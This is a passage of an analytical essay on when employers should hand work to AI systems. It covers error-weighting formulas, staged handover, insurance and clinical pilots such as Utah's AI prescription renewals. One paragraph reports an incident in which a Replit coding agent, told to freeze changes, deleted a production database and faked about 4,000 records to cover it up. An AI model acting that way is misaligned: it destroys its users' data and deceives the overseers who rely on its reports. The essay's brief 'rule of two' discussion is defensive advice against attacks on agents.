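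Reviewers' answers can also be improved after they are given. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users of a medical labelling platform look for cancerous cells, which made up 20% of the images. Combining nine yes-or-no votes per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities instead, and the researchers corrected them using images with known answers, the combined judgement missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Without such a correction, adding reviewers can increase the share of cancerous cells missed. In a separate experiment where 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed more.

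A blind second reading, in which a person does the case before seeing the system's answer, removes automation bias but takes as much labour as doing the job without AI. It also can't reveal an error that the person and the system both make. In the lung trial, it would have exposed the 12 errors that pathologists adopted from the AI, but it would have exposed the other 81 only where the pathologist's own wrong diagnosis differed from the AI's. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared independent double reading with a single reading plus planted cases, at the same workload for the first readers. With planted cases, readers found more targets but raised more false alarms, and they weren't clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. The study had only seven pairs of first readers, none of them radiologists, so it doesn't settle which method is better.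 An employer could use blind readings for the few kinds of case where a grave error is most likely, and for a random sample of the rest to find out what its ordinary reviewers miss.

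## Deciding what to hand over, and on what conditions

An employer that has counted the errors, tested the flags and timed the reviewers can combine the results in one formula and compare the candidates:

expected harm = m + w·g·(1 − d)·(1 − h) + c·r.

The table gives the values for 10,000 cases in the running example, with a severity weight of 100 and no outside checks. Each value is in units of one minor error.

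| Term | Meaning | Person | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | Minor errors that remain | 495 | 290 |
| w | Severity weight of a grave error | 100 | 100 |
| g | Grave errors made | 5 | 10 |
| d | Share of grave errors that their maker flags in time | 0.6 | 0.1 or 0.8 |
| h | Share of the rest that other checks catch | 0 | 0 |
| r | Cases that somebody reviews | 0 | 1,500 if d is 0.8 |
| c | Cost of one review, in minor errors | – | To be measured |

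The number of undetected grave errors is g·(1 − d)·(1 − h). Here d and h replace s and r from the earlier formulas, and r now stands for a number of cases.

### Completing the running example

The person scores 495 + 100 × 2 = 695. A system that flags 1 of its 10 grave errors scores 290 + 100 × 9 = 1,190 before review costs, so the person should keep the job. A system that flags 8 of 10 but requires 1,500 reviews scores 490 + 1,500c, where c is the cost of one review measured in minor errors. It beats the person only if c is less than 205/1,500, or about 0.14. If a minor error costs the company $20, that is about $2.70 per review, which pays for about five and a half minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour.

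Reviews can be worth doing even when the system still does worse than the person. The 1,500 reviews prevent 8 grave errors, which are as bad as 800 minor ones, so the reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than 0.53 minor errors. If each costs between 0.14 and 0.53, an employer that already uses the system should do the reviews, but an employer that still has the person should keep the person. Most of the cost of reviewing comes from false alarms. If the system flagged the same 8 errors with only 105 reviews, each review could cost almost 2 minor errors before the person became the better choice.

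The next table varies the severity weight and the share flagged, leaving out the cost of reviews.

| Weight of a grave error | Person | System flags 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 | 8 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 543 | 506 | 386 | 338 | 314 |
| 100 | 695 | 1,190 | 690 | 490 | 390 |
| 1,000 | 2,495 | 9,290 | 4,290 | 2,290 | 1,290 |

At 8 in 10, the system leads by 205 in every row, so people who disagree about w can still agree on this system and only need to find out what a review costs. At 1 in 10, the decision depends on w.

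### What the formula assumes

Above all, the formula assumes that reviewers correct every flagged error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) drops this assumption by adding the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of a review. A case then goes to a person only if leaving it to the machine would cost more than the two combined. A team with time for k reviews should take the k cases with the largest expected saving. In the running example, suppose that reviewers correct only 6 of the 8 grave errors the system flags. Four grave errors then get through in all, which raises the total cost to 690 + 1,500c and removes nearly all of the system's advantage. The system now beats the person only if a review costs less than 1/300 as much as a minor error.

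The formula also assumes that reviewers don't spoil correct work. If they also fix the minor errors they find, m falls. Reviewing 1,500 cases would turn up about 43 minor errors by chance alone, and fixing them would raise the break-even cost of a review from 0.14 to about 0.17.

Each count is also an estimate. The interval around 8 flags out of 10 is wide, so the system's total before reviews could be anywhere from 320 to 850.

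Finally, the formula treats cases as separate, although one unreviewed mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this for agents. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, k the expected harm of an unreviewed action before any spreading, and β the strength of the spread, the cost per action is

c(1 − a) + k·a·(1 + βa).

Without spreading (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when the harm k is above the review cost c, and nothing when it is below. With spreading, the employer should still review everything when k is above c, but when k is below c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed can lie between none and all, at a = (c − k)/(2βk). In the paper's example, k is a third of c and the best choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed, which corresponds to a β of about 1.28.

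### Saved wages and faster service

Employers automate jobs partly to save money, so the comparison has to include the savings. Suppose the person costs $10 a case and the system $1. Over 10,000 cases the employer saves $90,000, which equals the cost of 4,500 minor errors at $20 each. That is far more than any difference in the w = 100 row. Counting errors but not reviews, even the system that flags 1 grave error in 10 would cost less than the person, unless a grave error costs more than about $13,400.

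A figure of $13,400 may be generous for a lost payment, but it is far too low for a death, so an employer that finds the savings overwhelming should check whether it chose w with the real harm in mind. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a mathematical model of when replacing an employee minimises an organisation's costs, includes operational risk in those costs. It also assumes that the cost of AI capability grows no faster than the cost of human skill. If so, the savings will tend to be largest in highly skilled jobs, which often include the jobs where errors do the most harm.

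Adding these figures together also raises a fairness problem, because the employer keeps the saved wages while the customer or patient suffers the error. Faster service is different because the people exposed to the errors share in the benefit, especially those who would otherwise get no service. I think an employer should first calculate the harm without counting the saved wages, then ask whether the people who bear it would accept the exchange.

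### The whole role, part of it, or none

Handing over only the cases where a grave error can't arise often gets most of the benefit. Suppose all the grave errors fall in 500 of the 10,000 cases, such as invoices with new bank details, and minor errors are spread evenly. The staff keep the 500 and the system takes the other 9,500. Together they make about 300 minor errors, and 2 of the staff's grave errors go unnoticed, for a total of about 500. That is nearly as good as the system that flags 8 in 10 would be if reviews were free. This arrangement removes 95% of the staff's cases and doesn't require the system to notice its own errors.

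Dividing the cases this way depends on a rule that sorts them correctly before anyone works on them. If 2 of the system's 10 grave errors and 1 of the person's 5 are outside the 500, the total is about 660 when the system flags nothing. This is still below the person's 695, but an average of 3.6 grave errors get through instead of 2.

An employer can also make cases safe by limiting what the system can do. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, score each action an agent takes for the loss it could cause, and multiply the score by how irreversible the action is. An action that only reads data therefore scores zero, however uncertain the agent is. When they tested the score without each factor in turn, irreversibility proved the most important. They also argue that losses can be estimated only if the agent has a defined role with bounded permissions,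 such as "processing refunds under $50" rather than "helping in the finance department", because only such a role produces comparable records.

Another possibility is to keep the person in charge and use the system as an assistant, though this works only if the person checks its output well. Rabanser and colleagues would require more reliability from systems with more autonomy, since an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement.

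An employer should keep all the work with people when they do better than the AI under any plausible weighting of errors, or when the evidence is too thin and there is no safe way to collect more. In the second case, the employer should set a date to reassess, because results from last year's model are a poor guide to how this year's will perform.

### A weighted sum or a hard ceiling

Because the formula is a weighted sum, a large enough drop in minor errors can outweigh an increase in grave ones. A system that made no minor errors but let 6 grave ones through would score 600 and beat the person, even though three times as many people would be seriously harmed. An employer could rule this out with a ceiling of, say, 2 undetected grave errors per 10,000 cases, the person's own figure, and nobody would have to agree on w. The employer could also set a ceiling for a single cause, such as "no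 one fault may affect more than 20 customers before somebody stops it". The formula can't express that limit, because it counts twenty scattered errors the same as twenty from one fault on one morning.

But a ceiling only tests whether a system's rate of undetected grave errors is above or below a limit. A limit of 2 per 10,000 cases would reject a system that let 3 grave errors through and made no other errors, even though its total of 300 would be less than half the person's. It would accept the system that flags 8 in 10 even if each review counted as much as a minor error, which would bring that system's total to 1,990. Meeting the limit is also hard to prove, since by the rule of three it takes 15,000 cases without an undetected grave error to show that a system stays below 2 in 10,000. And a ceiling stricter than the human baseline would disqualify the staff too.

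The method of choosing should depend on whether money can compensate for the harm. A company can refund a misdirected payment, so a weighted sum is reasonable in that case. Where an error can kill somebody or bankrupt the firm, the employer should first exclude any candidate whose errors exceed a ceiling taken from the human baseline, then use the weighted sum to choose among the rest.

### Handing over in stages

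An employer can hand over work in stages. At first, the system works in parallel with the staff, and nobody uses its answers. Next, it drafts and a person approves each case. It then acts alone where a mistake can be undone, while somebody audits a random sample, and takes on more only after that. Utah's trial of AI prescribing moves through similar stages. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, expects permissions to widen gradually, with different systems earning different levels of autonomy.

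The employer should write down before each stage what would end it, because by the middle of a project people have reasons to explain away a bad result. One rule might be to stop the handover at the third grave error that the system fails to flag in 3,000 fully checked cases. If the system fails to flag 2 grave errors per 10,000 cases, this rule would stop it wrongly about 2% of the time. But if it fails to flag 9, like the system that flags 1 in 10, the rule would stop it only about half the time. Stopping at the sixth such error in 10,000 cases would stop the bad system 88% of the time, with about the same risk of stopping the good one, but it requires checking more than three times as many cases.

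Counting is therefore too slow to be the only safeguard. If the system makes a single grave error that every copy could repeat, the employer should immediately stop giving it that kind of case until somebody finds the cause. The employer should do the same if the system suddenly starts flagging its work more or less often. An employer that dismisses its staff on the first day of the trial can't use a stopping rule, because nobody is left to take the work back.

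### Limits on irreversible actions

Telling an AI agent not to do something doesn't prevent it from doing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent from the coding company Replit was told to freeze all changes, but deleted a production database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. If the agent had not had permission to delete the database, it could not have done so, however it interpreted the instruction.

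Delays also help. If the company holds each payment overnight, an error that the system notices after an hour is still caught in time. This raises d without improving the model, though it slows the service. Capping the amount of each payment reduces w instead.

Trout and colleagues also describe a "rule of two" for protecting agents from attackers. An agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make material changes. An agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up accounts and pays invoices does all three. A company using such an agent could let it prepare payments but have a person or a separate program release them.

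Reviewing only the risky actions can remove much of the tail risk. Xu and colleagues applied such a policy to 1,000 real records of coding agents, calling for a review only when it would avoid a loss greater than the cost of the review. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. They calculated losses using documented rules because no insurer has yet published a history of claims against agents. Experts audited 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which shows that the rules are reasonable but not that the dollar amounts are right.

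### Testing again after every update

A new model can be as accurate as the old one but hand over very different cases. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule was. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, Chow's rule says to escalate when the chance of being right is below 75%. By default, the models behaved as if they had very different thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano only at about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

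Telling a model how bad an error is helps some models more than others. When an error was four times as bad as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time by default, 76% after being told this, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, went from 62% to 64% when told, and to 79% with reasoning as well. Training on worked examples brought Qwen close to 100%, but only when it was given the true accuracy for each case, which nobody supplies in real work. Without that information, it produced its own figure and its score fell to about 84%.

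These models are well behind the best of late 2026, but the lesson for an employer doesn't depend on how capable they are. After an update, d and r can both change even if accuracy doesn't, so the old values no longer justify the handover. The system should go back at least one stage and be retested on the planted hazards and the known difficult cases before it regains its permissions. The supplier's contract should require notice of each update. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating performance tests about every quarter even without an update, because ways of attacking and testing models change.

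### Who pays for the rare large loss

When an AI system's error does serious harm, the employer often bears the cost. Suppliers commonly disclaim responsibility for consequential damage, as Xu and colleagues note, so the employer has to rely on its own insurance. Until recently, ordinary liability policies usually covered AI by default because they didn't mention it, an arrangement known as "silent AI".

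Insurers have begun to withdraw that cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and Insurance Journal (2026) describes three of them.

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it "arises out of" generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
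| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The insurer WR Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, it applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI is a minor part of the product. Such wording could leave an employer uninsured for a mistake a person made with some help from a chatbot.

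It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the forms filed, but the insurer AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its own. In July 2026 an expert who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Some insurers may prefer to charge more, since an exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

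The insurers worry most that many losses will arrive together. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims rather than one. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*). Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of policyholders.

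Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies doesn't solve this. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance of a common failure, which raises the average loss per customer from $1,000 to $101,000. The expected loss is then $2,000 per customer. If losses were independent, the average loss would get closer to $2,000 as the insurer took on more customers. With the common failure, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below about $10,000, however many customers there are. They therefore suggest a premium that adds a charge based on the worst 5% of outcomes to the expected loss. Even then, they would combine it with limits, exclusions or a public backstop.

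Insurers have begun to sell new policies for AI errors as older policies cover less. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover for chatbot errors developed by the start-up Armilla. It pays when performance falls well below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, so a customer needs a measured baseline to make a claim. Armilla AI (2026) has since raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and extended cover to autonomous agents. Araullo (2026), in *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*, describes a combined product with preset rules for which of the cyber, technology and AI policies pays. Beazley added cover for income lost when a company has to shut down an AI system, according to Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026). This makes a stopping rule cheaper to follow.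 In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized firms that use agents, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.

The highest limits on AI insurance so far are about $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments need limits 10 to 100 times higher. Their lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in a bigger market, but they are frank about the gaps in coverage. They even recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, because no single customer can control those failures. These may be the very errors an employer wanted to insure against. Without detailed logs, it will often be impossible to tell whether the model or the employer's own set-up was at fault.

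An employer can still learn something from asking an insurer for a quote. A premium based on tests of the employer's own system is an outside estimate of g and of the money at stake, made by a company that loses money if it guesses too low. A blanket exclusion is much weaker evidence, because it applies to good and bad systems alike. Even a carefully set premium reflects only losses that somebody could claim for, up to the policy limit. It leaves out patients who never learn that an error caused their injury, so w has to be higher than the insurer's figures imply.

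## Clinical work: prescriptions, triage, diagnosis and notes

Utah is handing prescription renewals, a routine task for doctors, to an AI system in stages. The company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there since January 2026, under an agreement that suspends some of the state's licensing rules. The state has published the agreement and some of the results, so outsiders can check how much can be learned from them about grave errors as well as average performance.

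### How Utah's pilot works

Patients prove their identity, photograph their pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in their health. The system confirms the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either renews it or transfers the patient to a doctor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It can supply 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It has to escalate if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

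The list covers about 190 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). But the list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list also includes a thyroid drug and a heart failure drug that need blood tests for safe use.

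The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, originally set three stages. Doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since changed the first stage. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to the next stage. Under the old rule, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been renewing blood pressure tablets, which would have provided little evidence about blood thinners. Even so, 250 renewals in a group without a grave error would only show that the rate of such errors is below about 1.2%, by the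 rule of three.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, starting with the share of requests approved, the rate of agreement with doctors and technical success. The last stage adds customer satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no minimum for any of these and doesn't require anyone to grade errors by harm, although Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns about. The state or the company can end the pilot at any time, but no set number of errors would automatically stop it. The office says that clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a set rate of agreement with doctors before they advance. That rate doesn't distinguish harmless differences of opinion from dangerous ones.

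### An agreement rate from a different task

In its application, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not from prescription renewals. The plans therefore differed in four cases, but the application doesn't describe how dangerous those differences were. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases, so at least 91 patients had a matching plan despite a different diagnosis. Many minor illnesses have the same treatment, which could explain this, but the study may also have used a loose standard for a match.

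In a prescription renewal, the diagnosis and the drug are already settled, and the danger is that something has changed since a doctor last saw the patient. A system could be very good at urgent care and still be bad at noticing such a change.

### Missed and needless escalations

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed those cases. Agreement rises to 97% if approval by either doctor is enough. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 69% of those escalations appropriate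 and 31% overcautious.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how many cases the system should have escalated but didn't. The table applies them to 1,000 requests.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Going by the first doctor | If either doctor's approval is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals recommended, and doctors agreed | 655 | 698 |
| Renewals recommended, but a doctor was needed | 65 | 22 |
| Appropriate escalations | 193 | 193 |
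| Needless escalations | 87 | 87 |
| Share of cases needing a doctor that the system escalated | 75% | 90% |

The system also escalated about 12% of the cases that didn't need a doctor, which is its false-alarm rate.

The 90% figure is probably too high. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could overturn objections but not approvals. A second doctor would probably have objected to some of the renewals the first approved. A fairer test would have two doctors independently judge every case in a random sample.

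Neither percentage measures the share of grave errors that the system notices, because a patient who should have had a blood test before a renewal is usually not in immediate danger. That share could fall if Doctronic makes the system less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. The state says it isn't in a hurry for that, and that its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate less. But fewer escalations would presumably reduce what Doctronic spends on doctors.

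### How serious the disagreements were

The state's best information on severity is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between its system and the doctors on a published scale of medical risk. All the reported cases were "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

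This is encouraging, but the company graded its own system's errors, and the update doesn't give the number of cases in each category. A doctor still had to approve every renewal at this stage, although Fortune (2026) described the pilot at its launch as needing no doctor. The absence of serious incidents is therefore due to both the system and the doctors. To estimate how the system would do alone, somebody has to grade what would have happened if the pharmacy had filled each prescription that a doctor stopped.

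KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published later figures in October, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed about 600 renewals, that is 2.2%, close to the 3% that both doctors had doubts about in the earlier data. These 13 cases are the most important in the pilot so far because they are the most likely to include a grave error. A description of each, with the drug and the likely harm, would be more useful than another agreement rate.

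The same figures show how little evidence there is. If only completed requests count towards the first stage, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by the end of September. Even 600 completed renewals without a serious incident would be consistent with a serious-incident rate of 1 in 200. It is also unclear what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests. Some patients may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or given up partway through, and others presumably saw a doctor. Anyone who went without their medicine could have come to harm that these figures don't include.

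### What the system and its reviewers can't see

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the doctor can agree on a wrong answer. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), who found no evidence in the public documents that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They write: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether such errors are rare. Finding them would require comparing a random sample of approved renewals with the patients' full records, or following the patients for several months.

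Slow harm is also easy to miss because nobody would report it as an incident. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state hadn't consulted it. For the American College of Physicians, Carney and Tipton urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello criticized the state early on for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board.

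The state replies that people often renew prescriptions with little information too. Its memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of each. Pharmacists in most states can also issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. Requiring full records would therefore hold the AI to a standard that some existing services don't meet. This is a fair point about the human baseline, but the state concedes that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, and that past records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

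According to the slides, doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This is only a partial baseline, because two doctors might disagree mostly about whether to wait for a routine test, while the AI's disagreements with them might include a few dangerous renewals. The state could learn more by giving the same requests to an ordinary clinic and having doctors grade both sets of decisions against full records.

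The comparison should also include the harm from missed medicine. The memorandum cites estimates that failing to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Some of these people would probably be safer with an imperfect renewal than with none. When the program launched, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track whether patients took their medicine, along with safety and cost. Three months later, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

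The state has begun to vary the rules by severity. It has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. For blood thinners, the memorandum proposes asking about signs of bleeding before every renewal and escalating if the patient reports any. It would also limit the first supply to 30 days and require a doctor's visit, including a kidney function check, at about 90 days. These rules would cause more needless escalations, but only for drugs where failing to escalate could kill a patient.

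In October 2026 Utah also allowed an AI system to recommend new prescriptions. Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and other topical medicines from an approved list. Doctors must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). The state launched it alongside a pilot for physical therapy after childbirth and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). A new prescription requires more judgement than a renewal, but a mistake with an acne cream usually does less harm than one with a blood thinner, so new acne prescriptions may be a safer starting point than renewals.

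### Chest X-rays, emergencies and hard diagnoses

An AI system and radiologists can miss the same number of abnormal chest X-rays but do different amounts of harm. Plesner and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tested a commercial AI system on X-rays from 1,961 patients in Denmark, 1,231 of whom had something abnormal. They adjusted the system until it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' original reports, then graded the severity of the misses.

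| Severity of the missed finding | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| All misses | 158 | 158 |

The system made nearly twice as many critical misses as the radiologists, about the same ratio as in the running example. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologists may have done better because they knew why each patient needed an X-ray and could look harder for the findings that would matter most.

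The study also suggests a solution, which is to make the system more cautious. When Plesner and colleagues set it to catch 98% of the abnormal X-rays, it still correctly cleared 385 of the 730 normal ones. It would miss about 25 abnormal X-rays, and radiologists would read the roughly four-fifths of all X-rays that it didn't clear. A hospital could save some work without accepting more critical misses. The X-rays date from 2020 and the system is now old, so a hospital would need to grade a current system's misses before relying on these figures.

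An average can also hide the worst errors in emergency triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, on 60 written cases with 16 variations each. It did worst on the least and most urgent cases. For true emergencies, 52% of its answers recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two.

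In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A test that only checked whether it recognised the danger would have overestimated its safety. Its recommendations also became less urgent in some borderline cases when the patient's friends or family played down the symptoms. These results cover one product at one time, and written cases can be harder or easier than a real conversation. A clinic considering such a system would also need to know how often its own nurses underestimate emergencies.

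The best recent results on diagnosis give only average accuracy. In a study published in Science in October 2026, Microsoft compared its MAI-DxO system with generalist doctors on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time and the doctors 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

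These differences are large enough to support an inference about severity. The system was wrong in 17% of the hard cases and the doctors in 64%, so the system would make more grave errors only if the share of its errors that are grave were at least 3.8 times the doctors' share. On the typical cases, it would have to be at least 2.7 times theirs. In the chest X-ray study, the AI's share was 1.9 times the radiologists'. At that ratio, Microsoft's system would make considerably fewer grave errors than the doctors in both groups of cases. At the running example's ratio of 3.3, it would make fewer on the hard cases but more on the typical ones. The system therefore probably makes fewer grave errors of diagnosis than generalists do on such cases, though grading its wrong answers would be a more direct test. A hospital would also need to know how often the system flags its wrong diagnoses as doubtful,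 and whether it performs as well with real patients.

### Errors in AI-written notes

Many doctors now use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, which the doctor then signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors, two more tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error was not refuted. Access to a patient record, which the products lacked, might have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding those errors, the figure is 24.8%.

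Some of the errors could do serious harm. One note listed half the prescribed dose of a painkiller. Another replaced ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

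Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings (77%) as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. The search had already discarded less important errors, so this percentage doesn't apply to all errors in AI-written notes. The count also includes repeats, as the 618 remaining findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

In a sample of a fifth of the notes, between 28% and 97% contained an error, depending on the standard. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instructions with lenient ones for that sample, the share of possible errors that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 findings they checked, but they also accepted all 13 rejected findings mixed in with them. The reported errors are therefore probably real, and a stricter reviewer of the notes would have found many more.

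Similar results can also look different if one study counts errors per sentence and another counts them per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If a note had 25 sentences and the errors were independent, about 31% of notes would contain at least one. A hospital comparing products should therefore test them all on the same consultations, with the same reviewers, and count errors in the same unit.

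Human notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a company that makes an AI note-taking product, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of doctors' notes. In a larger comparison of eleven AI products with 18 human note-takers, the AI notes scored lower on every measure of quality. Neither result shows whose errors were more dangerous. Doctors may also find some AI errors harder to notice, since an invented examination reads like a real one.

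The products tended to fill gaps with invented details instead of marking them as unknown. A doctor who read "allergies: inaudible" in a note would know exactly what to ask again. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the products marked a gap, so the study can't give a rate of self-detection. Until products mark gaps reliably, doctors with little time should probably check the allergies, medicines and examination findings first, because many of the dangerous errors were there.

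### Where AI has reduced serious harm

Interval cancers are a good measure of undetected grave errors in breast screening. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. Some are new, and others were visible on the earlier mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported interval cancers from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk and sent most to a single radiologist, which reduced the number of readings by 44%.

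| Outcome | Screening with AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, total | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that replacing the second radiologist for most women did not make screening much worse, and suggests it may have helped. The AI group also had 27% fewer of the more aggressive interval cancers, so there is no sign that the AI detected more cancers by finding harmless ones and missing dangerous ones. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if none did.

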